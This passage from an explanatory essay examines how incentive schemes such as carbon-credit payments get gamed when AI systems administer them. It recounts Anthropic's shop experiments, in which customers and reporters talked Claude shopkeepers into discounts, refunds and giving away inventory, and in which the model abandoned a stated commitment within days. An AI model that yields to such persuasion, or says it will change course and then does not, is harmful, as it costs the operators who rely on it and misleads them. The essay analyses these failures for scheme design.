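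Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023) point out in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, another version of the study, that developers who rely on retraining learn about manipulation only from the algorithm's bad decisions. That may be tolerable when each mistake is a small loan, but in a carbon market a mistake may be a batch of credits that buyers have already counted against their own emissions.

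The simulated operator always learns the correct payment afterwards, but a real environmental operator often has only a list of the claims it approved, including any false ones. To retrain safely, it needs its own measurements from a random sample of sites. It should also record which rule applied to each figure, so that it can see how participants responded.

### Holding back to keep the next target easy

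Retraining also affects honest participants. If a model estimates each firm's baseline from that firm's latest figures, a firm that makes a large cut this year gets a harder target next year. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*.

Suppose a factory emits 1,000 tonnes a year and can avoid 100 of them for €6 a tonne each year. A two-year scheme pays €10 a tonne and sets each year's baseline at the previous year's emissions.

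| Factory's plan | Payment | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in both years | €1,000 | €1,200 | −€200 |
| Wait and cut only in the second year | €1,000 | €600 | €400 |

The scheme pays only once for a reduction that lasts two years, because the first year's cut lowers the second year's baseline to 900. The factory therefore does better by waiting, and the scheme loses 100 tonnes of real reductions. An inspector would find nothing wrong, because the factory reported its emissions accurately.

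Fixing the baseline for several years removes this incentive, and so does calculating it from other firms' emissions. But a fixed baseline gradually becomes outdated, so the operator has to weigh the emission reductions lost by updating it against the money wasted by not updating it. An AI system that retrains every month keeps updating the baseline, which penalizes early cuts, and the operator may not notice that this is happening.

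### Customers who talked an AI into discounts

A language model can also decide payments case by case, after reading what the participant has written. Anthropic tested something similar by having one of its Claude models run a shop. In the first phase, which Anthropic described in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over an office messaging service. The customers were mostly Anthropic employees, who soon tried to get the model to misbehave.

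Customers talked the model into offering many discount codes, and it gave away items from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee asked whether a 25% staff discount made sense when 99% of the customers were staff. The model agreed and said it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days, and the shop lost money.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a second phase, in which the shopkeeper ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with better record-keeping tools and a second AI system as its manager. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. After the manager was added, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the manager tripled the number of refunds, doubled the store credits, and approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. It ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its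 blind spots.

One of the most effective changes was a fixed procedure requiring the AI shopkeeper to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. However, Anthropic made many changes during the same period, so the results don't show how much the newer models contributed. Customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts. Wall Street Journal reporters, who were new to the AI, got it to give away its entire inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

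Anthropic hadn't trained the models as shopkeepers or added special defences. Current models are much stronger, but they may still be inconsistent. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes a later shop whose AI manager dismissed an employee for being late to 17 of 23 shifts, but first had to be reminded of a policy it had written.

The small model suggests that a participant's unsupported pleading should have almost no effect on the payment, however reasonable it sounds. Writing another message takes almost no effort, so c is tiny. At c = 0.01 and a price of €10, b = 1 would produce 1,000 false credits. To bring that down to 5, the operator would have to lower b to about 0.07.

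An AI system could read an invoice and extract the figures, and ordinary software could then apply a published formula to them. The AI could hold a payment or ask for more evidence, but only a person could approve more than the formula allows. This protects the operator better than the participant, who needs a way to reach a person when the AI holds up an honest claim. If the AI does have some discretion over amounts, the operator should cap the total cost of everything it grants, including refunds as well as discounts.

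### Which lessons carry over to AI-administered schemes

Most of the older failures were possible because operators paid for a record of the outcome rather than the outcome itself. They still do when an AI system calculates the payment from meters, satellite images or photographs. Designers should still compare the reward with the cost of producing the harm, and check that nobody can profit by undoing and redoing the work. If the formula is too complicated to read, they can test it by running sequences of undone and redone work through it and adding up the payments.

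In many of the older cases, participants could also read the rules. The refrigerant plants knew their caps, and the Maine paper mills knew which days set their baselines. A household whose payment depends on a model with hundreds of inputs is in a weaker position, as the Kenyan participants were when the formula was secret. But a company that files thousands of claims can change one figure at a time and see how the payment changes. Complexity therefore protects a scheme's operator much better against gaming by small participants than by large ones or by software firms that file claims for many households.

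Slow correction made several of the older losses worse. An AI system can change a payment rule overnight, but faster updates don't necessarily reduce gaming. The Citi Bike riders, for example, timed their trips to the resets. Frequent changes also make an honest participant's income harder to predict.

Penalties are harder to carry over to a scheme whose model has learned its own payment rule, because a participant can reasonably ask which duty it broke by earning as much as the model would pay. An AI-administered scheme therefore still needs written duties like the one Linde broke.

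The comparison with a fixed formula is weakest where the AI system has discretion. Nobody could get an exception from the formula for HFC-23 credits by arguing for one. People can persuade a human official, but the next official may refuse. A message that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others until the operator changes something, so a single successful trick could spread through a whole scheme in a day.

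An AI system may be safer than the people it replaces in one respect, because it doesn't depend on the plant it audits for next year's fee, as Gujarat's auditors did, and has no promotion to protect. But the company that supplies the model can still have a conflict of interest if it sells other services to the participants, as China's station operators did. The scheme's operator should check who else pays the supplier before letting the model set payments.
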